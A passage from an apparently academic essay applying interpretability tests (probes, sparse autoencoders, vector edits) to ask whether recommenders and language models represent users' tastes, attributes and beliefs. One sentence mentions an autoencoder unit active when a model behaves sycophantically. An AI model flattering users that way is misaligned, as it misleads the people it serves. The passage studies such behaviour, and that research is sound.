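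*Mental AI* suggests measuring people's responses independently of the system's output, waiting to disclose the system's inferences, and randomly choosing who sees them. The streaming service could ask new users about romances before recommending any, then hide the banner from a random half of those who get romance-filled pages. If reported enjoyment of romances later rose only among the people who saw the banner, the banner would be the likely cause, and their answers would be weak evidence that the vector had been right about them.

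## Tests on the embeddings of recommender systems

Because engineers can change a user vector and see what happens to the recommendations, they can test claims about what it represents. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for such tests. Harding, a philosopher, wrote them for language models and chose conditions that most theories of representation accept in some form:

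- **Information:** the vectors carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a vector can be wrong about the property.

Harding treats these as parts of a theory rather than a complete one, since they may not determine which of several properties a vector represents, but each comes with an experiment.

### Harding's tests on the toy recommender

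To test whether user embeddings contain information about a property, such as whether a person enjoys romances, researchers train a probe. They collect the vectors of many users along with the right answer for each, fit a simple classifier to some of these users, and check it on the rest. The probe has to do better than a method that doesn't use the vectors, such as always guessing the most common answer. It also has to be simple, because a powerful classifier could infer the property from traces that the recommender itself never uses.

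In the earlier service with 100 users, those whose vectors had a positive second number usually enjoyed romances. A probe that predicts "enjoys romances" whenever that number is positive classifies 80 users correctly, compared with 50 for giving everyone the same answer. The vectors therefore pass this test for taste.

To test whether a system uses the information, researchers remove it and check whether the system performs worse. In one common method, they train a linear probe, delete from every vector the direction the probe relies on, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. In the toy system, this means setting everyone's second number to zero. Every click probability for the romance then becomes 0.50, and the average squared error of the predictions rises from 0.24 to 0.25.

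The system was clearly using something in that number, but deleting the number removed information about people's tendency to click as well as their taste. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, and that the output get worse in the way we would expect from losing this particular property.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the vector and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because an internal vector marks "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change the vector until probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping everything else the same. If the model then labels the sentence grammatical, the vector was misrepresenting the word.

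We can try this in the toy system by flipping the sign of the second number for the 20 people whose clicks don't match their tastes. This makes click predictions worse, raising the average squared error for these people from 0.24 to 0.28. But it improves the autoplay feature, where the task is to play films that people will enjoy. All 50 people the system plays romances to now enjoy them, up from 40. Both results agree with what Shea's theory implied about the two tasks.

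The toy test still doesn't meet Harding's standard, because changing what a single number indicates about taste also changes what it indicates about clicking. A larger network might encode the two separately. Harding also accepts that if no experiment can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the vector represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds things to test

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that suggests candidates, by describing each vector as a sum of a few ingredients from a long list. Given a user vector u, it computes a list of activities a and then a rebuilt vector û:

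a = ReLU(Wu + b)

û = Da

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and the corresponding number in a determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts W, b and D to make û close to u. It also penalizes the total activity, so most of the numbers in a end up at zero.

Suppose the list of directions includes (1, 0) for horror, (0, 1) for romance and (0.6, 0.8) for romantic horror. The autoencoder could rebuild the user vector (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 of horror and 1.6 of romance, for a total activity of 2.8. It could also use 2 of romantic horror alone, which the penalty favours because the total activity is lower. The list can therefore have more entries than the vector has numbers, with a separate entry, or unit, for each common combination.

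*From Insight to Intervention* (2026), which uses the method to study popularity bias, explains that this pressure pushes each unit to specialise in a single interpretable feature. Researchers then name each unit based on the items or users that activate it most, often with the help of a language model. A good name is evidence only that the unit carries the information. To test whether the recommender uses that information, researchers change the unit's activity, rebuild the vector and compute new recommendations.

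### Units that describe products

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied this method to fashion products on Amazon. They treated each of about nine million ratings as a sign of interest and used matrix factorisation to learn 20 numbers for each user and each product. They then trained an autoencoder with 50 units on the product vectors. A language model named each unit based on the 25 products that activated it most. Six units responded to women's products, such as dresses, lingerie and shoes.

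For 50 users, the researchers multiplied the activity of these six units by 1.5 or by 0.5 and looked at each person's top 50 recommendations:

| Activity of the six units | Women's products | Men's products |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% |

The shares moved in the expected direction, but one percentage point is only about 25 of the 2,500 recommendations. Larger multipliers gradually raised the women's share further, which makes a fluke less likely. However, the paper reports no comparison with six randomly chosen units, and changing those might have shifted the shares by a similar amount.

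Alfasi and colleagues describe these edits as changes to a "user representation" and connect the units with "gender-oriented fashion preferences". But the autoencoder learned its units only from product vectors, and the units' names come from product categories. The units therefore concern differences between products. The experiment used no independent information about the users, such as their gender.

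Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, trained autoencoders on user vectors as well as item vectors. An autoencoder can rebuild every vector fairly accurately and still change which films rank highest, so they added a training penalty for differences between the original scores and the scores computed from the rebuilt vectors. Without this penalty, recommendation lists based on the rebuilt vectors matched the original lists poorly.

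They tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.FM, and again used a language model to name the units. To check the names, they measured the share of each unit's top 50 items that belonged to the named genre. In the matrix factorisation model for films, this share was 100% for comedy, horror and science fiction, but 52% for crime and 48% for animation. One unit responded to popularity rather than genre, and its top 50 films were, on average, among the most popular 6%, roughly.

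In their main intervention, Arviv and colleagues increased the activity of one unit in Bob Dylan's vector. Dylan then rose into the top 30 recommendations for people who mostly listen to metal, pop or electronic music. The edit did not change the listeners' vectors, so it shows that the system uses the unit to represent what kind of artist Dylan is.

The paper also mentions user-side edits, such as reducing horror recommendations for sensitive users. Being sensitive to horror is a fact about someone's mind, but the system doesn't need to represent it for this kind of edit to work. Engineers only need to know which users are sensitive and which unit corresponds to horror films.

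### Editing a user's own vector

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, edited user vectors directly. They took recommenders in which one network turns a person's history into a vector and another turns the vector into scores, and placed a sparse autoencoder between the two. With only 32 of the autoencoder's units active per user, a recommender called ELSA retained 97% of its original success at finding films hidden from it, so these units preserve nearly everything the scoring network needs.

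Spišák and colleagues labelled the units with tags that viewers had attached to films. The tags with the most distinctive patterns of activity were mostly names, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond. In two of the three versions they examined, "boring" had the least distinctive pattern. Unlike "James Bond", "boring" describes a viewer's reaction rather than the film. However, this is weak evidence about individual users, because people disagree about which films are boring and the tag counts pool their opinions.

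To steer the recommendations, the researchers scale a user's activities so that they add up to 1, then mix in some of a chosen unit:

new activities = (1 − s) × old activities + s × chosen unit

With s = 0.15, a unit that had 5% of the user's total activity would rise to 0.85 × 5% + 15% ≈ 19%. One user in the study mostly watched classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Strengthening the "love story" unit added *Titanic* to this user's recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's profile.

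The researchers then tested steering on many users. They hid part of each person's history, found the tag that stood out most in the hidden part, and steered towards it. In ELSA, mild steering produced more films with that tag while keeping the recommendations relevant. In another recommender, MultVAE, strengthening the unit that best represented the tag failed completely, because the same units were often the best match for many different tags. Choosing the unit most unique to each tag worked better, but less well than steering in ELSA.

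These results show that ELSA's scoring network responds to the units in a user's vector. They don't fully meet Harding's test for use, which requires that the system's normal performance get worse without the information. Strengthening a "David Lynch" unit could make the system recommend Lynch's films to a user whose recommendations never depended on that unit.

Steering towards the hidden films is also fairly close to a test for misrepresentation, since it moves the vector towards what the person watched. If the recommendations improved, we could say the original vector was wrong about the person's viewing. We would need different evidence to say it was wrong about their taste.

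Spišák and colleagues suggest that a user's active units can be interpreted as the model's internal representation of that user's preferences. But they define a concept as a meaningful property of an item, and their tests concern these properties. The best-supported interpretation is that the units represent the kinds of films in the user's history.

### Profiles written in plain English

A recommender that describes each user in words may still not represent the user's tastes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) examines a system in which one language model writes a profile of each user from their reviews, and a second predicts the user's rating of a film from the profile and the film's title. A profile might begin "I like romantic comedies", so we would expect the second model's internal vectors to distinguish romance fans from crime fans.

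The vectors formed clear clusters, but these followed the wording of the profiles rather than the genres people had reviewed. The clusters' agreement with each person's main genre was 0.0008, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

A probe trained to predict each user's most-reviewed genre from their vector did little better. Of the 1,500 users, 795 had mostly reviewed romances, 530 crime films and 175 action films. Always guessing romance would be right 53.0% of the time, but the probe was right only 44.9% of the time. It beat a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which was right 40.6% of the time, so the vectors may contain a little information about genre.

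Mamie and van den Bergh then added the average difference between crime and romance fans' vectors to the user vectors. When they added enough of it, the probe's estimated probability that the user was a crime fan rose from 6.4% to 100%. Part of this rise was guaranteed, because the probe uses the same difference they added. The recommendations hardly changed. The average predicted rating for crime films went from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330.

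Rewriting the profile had a larger effect, but not the intended shift in genre preference. Replacing a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers raised predicted ratings by 0.07 on average, and the increase did not differ significantly between crime, romance and action films. Across a sample of users and films, profiles accounted for about half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mostly by raising or lowering a person's ratings for all films together. Only 4% of the variation depended on the combination of profile and film title, or 16% when the model also received descriptions of the films.

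The system therefore seems to use a profile mainly to estimate how generously someone rates films. Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data, which contained only films that people had chosen and reviewed. The data included no examples of a romance fan paired with a film they would avoid, so the model could reduce its error by learning which people give high ratings and which films receive them. When the researchers mixed one film that a person had reviewed with 99 others, the version with descriptions ranked it no better than chance. A matrix factorisation model trained to rank films placed it above about 81% of the candidates.

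### Comparing user vectors with surveys

All the evidence so far comes from what people watched, bought or reviewed, or from facts about the items. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, also compared user vectors with people's answers to surveys. These Amazon researchers treat a user vector as a weighted sum of "behavioural modes", such as dog lover or new parent:

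u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction for one mode, and each w is the share of the person's behaviour that follows it.

The first test of the idea used 100,000 simulated shoppers. Each shopper had two to six of 75 modes, and a language model wrote a matching purchase history. An autoencoder trained on the resulting user vectors recovered 73 of the 75 modes, although it often split a mode across several units. In this experiment, however, "dog lover" means only someone who buys dog products.

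The researchers then studied the purchases of about 5,000 real Amazon customers, some of whom had said in a survey that they became parents or moved home in 2021. They selected units whose names fitted each event and ranked the customers by how active those units were. For example, they counted how many of the 226 new parents were in the top 226 places. Averaged over the two events, the top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many of the right people as a random selection would, compared with 2.1 times as many for a method based on a text summary of each person's purchases.

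These answers are better evidence than another set of purchases because they came from outside the purchase log. But the researchers left out events such as divorce and changing jobs because too few people reported them or they did not show up in what people bought. The result therefore applies to events that change people's shopping. Becoming a parent is also not a state of mind, though it affects many mental states.

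On MovieLens, Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether units could pick out people by their self-reported age, gender and occupation. A randomly chosen member of a group ranked above a randomly chosen non-member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also found units that tracked how many films someone had watched rather than which ones. They identified these units by comparing the people who activated a unit with others who had watched a similar number of films.

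The labels for taste are less independent. A person counted as a fan of a director or genre after watching at least three films from a list. This made 1,724 of the 6,040 users fans of classic samurai films, slightly more than the 1,682 fans of Disney animation. The rule matched strings of letters in film titles, so *Ran*, the name of a samurai film, also matched "Dr. Strangelove" and "Young Frankenstein". Many of the 1,724 users may therefore never have seen a samurai film.

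*SimUSER* (2025) examined something closer to a state of mind, using a language model to predict people's scores on the Big Five personality traits from the films they had watched. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.279 with 10 films and 0.155 with 50. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, guessing the average for everybody would give an error of about 0.16, roughly the same as the error with 50 films. Like the study that predicted personality from Facebook likes, *SimUSER* started from people's behaviour and not from a recommender's user vectors.

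### How the studies score

The table applies Harding's criteria to the five studies that examined the internal vectors of recommenders. The verdicts are not the researchers' own.

| Study | Information | Use | Misrepresentation | Best-supported property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfasi and colleagues | Yes, about product categories | Weak evidence | Not tested | Type of product |
| Arviv and colleagues | Yes, about genre and popularity | Partial evidence, from an item vector | Not tested | Type of film or artist |
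| Spišák and colleagues | Yes, about film tags | Partial evidence, strongest in ELSA | Not directly tested | Kinds of films in a person's history |
| Mamie and van den Bergh | At most a trace, about genre | None found for genre | Not tested | How generously a person rates |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Yes, about purchases and some life events | Not tested | Not tested | Patterns of buying or viewing |

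None of these properties is clearly mental. Rating generously comes closest, but it could reflect enthusiasm, politeness or a habit of reviewing only one's favourite films.

Researchers could use the survey data from Kozaczuk and colleagues' study to test for misrepresentation, at least for parenthood. They could find people who had reported a new baby but whose vectors showed no sign of one, strengthen the "new parent" unit, and check whether a recommender then predicted their later purchases better. The same test for enjoyment would require people to report what they enjoy, especially those whose clicks don't match their enjoyment.

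## Tests on language models and other policy networks

Researchers can know an artificial agent's preferences in advance, as with the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what such agents would do next from their observed behavior.

### Agents with known goals

The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. The experimenters gave each agent its own set of rewards for reaching the objects, and so in effect chose which object it preferred.

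ToMnet turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and sums these vectors to get the agent's embedding, much as some recommenders sum vectors for the items a person has viewed. A second vector summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and the rest of the network uses both to predict the agent's behaviour. In the first experiments, the network learned only from the agents' behaviour, without access to their rewards.

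When each embedding had two numbers, agents with different favourite objects ended up in different regions. ToMnet could also distinguish preference from convenience. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents such a high penalty for moving that they generally went to the nearest object. If ToMnet's input showed an agent taking a long route to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would seek the orange object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had gone to the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to a nearby one next time. The toy recommender can't make this distinction, because a click on a romance counts the same whether A scrolled past forty films to find it or saw it first.

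In a harder version, the agents were themselves policy networks. Some were blind, some could see a small area around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet now needed embeddings of eight numbers, and the researchers struggled to see any structure in them. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in each embedding, two of the numbers sorted the agents by type, two sorted them by favourite object, and the other four carried no information. The embeddings also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, which followed walls in opposite directions. Swapping one group's average embedding for the other's changed the direction of travel that ToMnet predicted, so the network was using the difference between the groups.

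The blind agents also had favourite objects, but they couldn't show these preferences in their behaviour, and their embeddings contained nothing about them. A's love of romances in paperback is hidden from the toy recommender in the same way.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. Needing that much data makes ToMnet a poor model of how babies learn, but it doesn't change what the embeddings separated.

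Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted a test that psychologists use with children. In the original, Sally leaves an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child says where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before collecting it. The objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached that square. The agent could see the swap only if it happened within two squares of it, whereas ToMnet received the whole grid as input.

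Agents that saw the object move usually stopped heading back to its old location, and the others went back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns, but it also predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents slightly, as if they could see a little further than they really could.

The results were similar when ToMnet had seen no swaps in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues take this to mean that ToMnet implicitly understands that agents act on their own view of the world, even when it is mistaken. But Povinelli and Vonk's objection to the chimpanzee experiments also applies here. ToMnet may have learned only that an agent's next step depends on the path it has taken and the objects near it, which is enough to predict both patterns.

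In a final experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. It learned to predict false reports as well as true ones. But the reports did not affect what the agents did, and the researchers acknowledge that an observer of real people would not have such direct access to their beliefs.

### Reading a user's age from a chat

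A language model can also compute a temporary user vector from the conversation, as some recommenders do from recent history. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about users in the internal vectors of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. To get conversations with known facts about the user, they had language models play users of a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the vector at the end of that sentence.

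The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy the users' wording could explain. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Probe on the model's vectors | Classifier using wording alone | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
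| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The first two columns are almost the same, and every probe's score lies within the margin of error of the classifier's. The probes therefore don't clearly beat a method that ignores the model's vectors, as Harding's first criterion requires. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room for improvement it uses:

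share of the gap closed = (probe − wording) / (best possible − wording)

For gender, with 100% as the best possible score, this is (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.25. But a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Some other probes do much better by this measure. Garg also looked at published probes that classify statements as true or false. After training on comparisons between numbers, a classifier using wording alone scored 49% on statements about Spanish and English translations, no better than guessing, while the probes on language models' vectors scored 97%.

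The wording in Chen and colleagues' data reveals so much about each attribute because role-playing models wrote the conversations to reflect it. Garg found that the users' own messages contained nearly all the clues. The classifier scored lower, at 76% to 90%, when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, so it had partly learned the first model's writing style.

Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents the user's attributes. People also rely on wording to guess a stranger's age. Conversations in which word frequencies are misleading would provide a more informative test. For example, a woman of 70 might quote her grandson's slang at length and ask what it means. A classifier that counts words might classify her as a teenager, but most readers would not.

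### What the edits add

Chen and colleagues also edited the model's vectors while it was answering questions. They trained a second set of probes on the vector at the end of the user's last message, then moved the model's vectors along the directions these probes found. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for instance once with an edit towards "female" and once towards "male". GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the edits.

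GPT-4 succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases (last column of the table), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Garg's comparison doesn't undermine this result, because the result concerns how the vectors affect the model's output, not what a probe can read from them. The edits show that these directions can change the model's answers in ways that fit the attribute.

The best directions for reading an attribute differed from the best directions for changing the answers. For gender, the first set of probes was more accurate than the second (94% against 91%), but edits with the first set succeeded less often (80% against 93%). This illustrates why Baker and colleagues distinguish usable information from information that a system uses.

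It is harder to say what the directions represent. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. A travel agent who thought a customer was short of money would recommend the cheaper flight, but wouldn't deny that direct flights existed. The edit may have changed the model's estimate of the user's income, or made the model more likely to say things that often appear in conversations with poorer people.

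These tests also compare two opposite edits, so they don't show that the model relies on the same directions in an ordinary conversation. The experiments that strengthened "David Lynch" units in recommenders had a similar limitation.

Even if the directions represent a user's age, gender, education and status, none of these is a state of mind, and a model could represent all four correctly without representing what the user wants.

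### A user vector made from the model's own answers

The 13 user attributes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) include demographics, such as gender and income, but also intent, emotional state and trust in AI. Some of the others, such as a hostile style of conversation, are closer to behaviour than to states of mind.

Their method uses two copies of the same language model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a learned matrix A compresses one of its internal vectors, h, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

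v = Ah

The second copy never sees the conversation. It receives a multiple-choice question about the user, and a second learned matrix, B, adds the information in v to its own internal vector g:

g ← g + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers much as the model does after reading the conversation. If the model gives a 70% probability that a user has a middle income, the second copy should learn to do the same from the 128 numbers alone.

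Probes could read the model's answers from v almost as well as from the full vector, but v was more effective for editing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on v changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for edits of the same size based on the full vector and 13% for edits in random directions. The advantage of v was smaller in the other two models tested, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

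The rise from 21% to 78% is partly because v and B were trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions, and the edits were scored on questions of the same kind. The researchers also give examples in which an edit changed open-ended text, such as a film recommendation. The 78% is an average over all the attributes, so it doesn't show how well edits to the mental ones worked.

The edits were not very precise either. Changing one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time, on average. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since someone who learns that a stranger went to university might also revise their guess about that person's income. But the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.91, so the "intent" direction may represent how friendly the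 user seems in general. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's estimate of the user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

Holmov and colleagues study who the model takes the user to be, and deliberately set aside who the user really is. Suppose a user is poor but the model answers that the user is rich. Training then counts v as correct if it makes the second copy answer "rich". According to teleosemantics, v would therefore represent the model's answer rather than the user's income. The internal vector h could still represent the user's income incorrectly, but we would need to know what the user actually earns to test this.

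The method has an advantage over Chen and colleagues' because many of its conversations came from real users. Holmov and colleagues compared probes trained on these data with probes trained on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 on new messages with such cues but only 0.43 on the natural data, where the right answer was whatever the model inferred. Probes on v scored 0.70 and 0.67, respectively. A direction found using messages that state an attribute may therefore not be the one that matters when a model has to infer it.

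The three models arranged users in similar ways. On a standard measure of similarity between two sets of vectors, which runs from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.75, compared with 0.01 for a shuffled control. When one model's user vectors were rotated to fit another model, and the two models disagreed about a user, the second switched to the first model's answer 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

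This agreement makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of one model's training. But all three models learned from large amounts of human text, which contains the same stereotypes about who says what. The shared structure could reflect those stereotypes, just as a recommender's vectors could reflect viewing histories instead of tastes.

### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories to test whether language models keep what a character believes separate from what is true. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers followed each version with one of two statements:

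| | "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

They trained probes on the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes for whether Noor believed it did no better than chance on most heads, but were right more than 80% of the time on some heads in the middle layers.

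This result is harder to explain by wording than the results about users' ages. Noor believes one of the two statements if she saw the swap and the other if she didn't. Knowing only which statement it is, or only whether she saw the swap, gives the right answer half of the time, so a probe needs vectors that combine the two.

Zhu and colleagues then moved the heads' outputs in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the edit did more than make the model answer as if every character were mistaken. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, and the edit mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

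The same direction also helped Mistral predict what mistaken characters would do, raising its accuracy from 30% to 40%. This state contributes both to judging what Noor thinks and to predicting how she will act, so it begins to resemble the hub that Whiten proposed as a sign of mindreading. But it might represent something simpler, such as what Noor has and hasn't seen.

Failures on such tests don't necessarily mean that a model can't represent beliefs. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to these stories, such as making a bag transparent, could make language models answer incorrectly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports later work that traced many of the errors to the models' weak grasp of the physical world. When researchers spelled out what the change implied, many of the errors disappeared.

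### Whether predictions and inferences fit together

A model with a theory of how minds produce actions should be able to predict what someone will do from what they believe and want, and infer what they believe or want from what they do. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o can do both.

In their first scenario, a man stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the containers held, what the man thought they held and which fruit he liked, and asked GPT-4o to predict which container he would open in each of the 243 combinations. Of the simple models they used for comparison, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with one that took account of costs, beliefs and desires. A second scenario had the same logical structure, but the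 choice was between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90 minutes.

A general theory of minds should give similar predictions in the matching cases, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two scenarios had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When it inferred beliefs and desires from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires. The result for desires matters more for recommenders, since preferences are closer to desires than to beliefs.

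*Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, uses Bayes' rule to compare GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the man will walk to the basket if he dislikes apples and a 20% chance if he likes them, and assigns equal probability to the two beforehand. If he walks to the basket, the model should then give a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 that he dislikes apples. The test checks only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so the figures don't have to be realistic.

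GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs and desires mostly did not match those that its own predictions implied. In the fruit scenario, the two did not correlate positively. In the film scenario, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but 0.03 for beliefs. In a more lenient test, the researchers put each inferred belief or desire back into GPT-4o's predictions and checked whether it led to the action that the man had taken. In the film scenario, it did in 81% to 89% of cases, but there were only two possible actions, and many different states of mind would lead to either one.

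These results suggest that GPT-4o answered the two kinds of question in different ways. It may still have had internal states about people's beliefs and used them inconsistently. The tests date from November 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

The same test would be useful for a recommender that is said to infer satisfaction. Engineers could find out what the system predicts a satisfied viewer will do next, then check whether it infers satisfaction when viewers do that.

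### When a direction amounts to an attitude

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is active whenever a user wants to watch a romance. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2025) gives reasons to think this isn't yet enough to say the model believes the user wants a romance. He distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. "User", "want" and "romance" are concepts. "The user wants a romance" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Believing it is one attitude towards it, and having it as a goal is another.

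A model can activate the right concepts without combining them into the right proposition. The sentences "I want a romance but my husband wants a horror film" and "I want a horror film but my husband wants a romance" contain the same concepts. A direction that responds equally to both could represent at most that somebody wants a romance. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that addresses part of this problem. They trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country, to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Similar probes might show which person a model connects with which desire.

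The network's attitude toward a proposition also matters. If a novelist asks a chatbot to suppose that its user secretly loves romances, the chatbot could represent that proposition without believing it. A chatbot built to sell romances could have "the user wants a romance" as a goal and try to make it true. One way to tell these attitudes apart is to have the user say, outside the story, that they can't stand romances. A belief should then change, whereas a goal might lead the chatbot to try to persuade the user.

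Standard probes are not well suited to this task because, as Chalmers points out, it is unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals without independent information about a system's goals. Sparse autoencoders have a different limitation: most of the features identified with them seem to be concepts, and some may not even be concepts. For example, a unit in one of Anthropic's models is active when the model is being sycophantic, which could reflect the model's behavior rather than any thought about sycophancy.

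Editing a network's internal vectors gives better evidence. Chalmers discusses a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. When researchers changed its internal vectors from "black tile on this square" to "white tile on this square", the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this makes a stronger case that the network has an attitude about the state of the board, because the vector both carries the information and guides what the network does with it.

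Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether a network can have beliefs by defining "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has them, since it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. Ramsey would disagree about the thermostat. If we accept Chalmers's category, the toy recommender could have a generalised belief about A, but we would still have to decide whether that belief was about A's tastes or A's clicks.

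The link between beliefs, desires and actions suggests a way to decide this in a language model. Chalmers thinks it is probably part of the nature of beliefs and desires that people act in ways they believe will get them what they want. So if a direction represents wanting romances, its effect on the model's predictions should depend on what the user believes. Suppose A, who mistakenly believes that all the romances are dubbed, has told the model so and refuses to watch dubbed films. Strengthening a direction for wanting romances should hardly change the predicted probability that A clicks on one tonight, but it should raise the prediction for tomorrow, once A has learned about the subtitles. Strengthening a direction for clicking on romances should raise both predictions.
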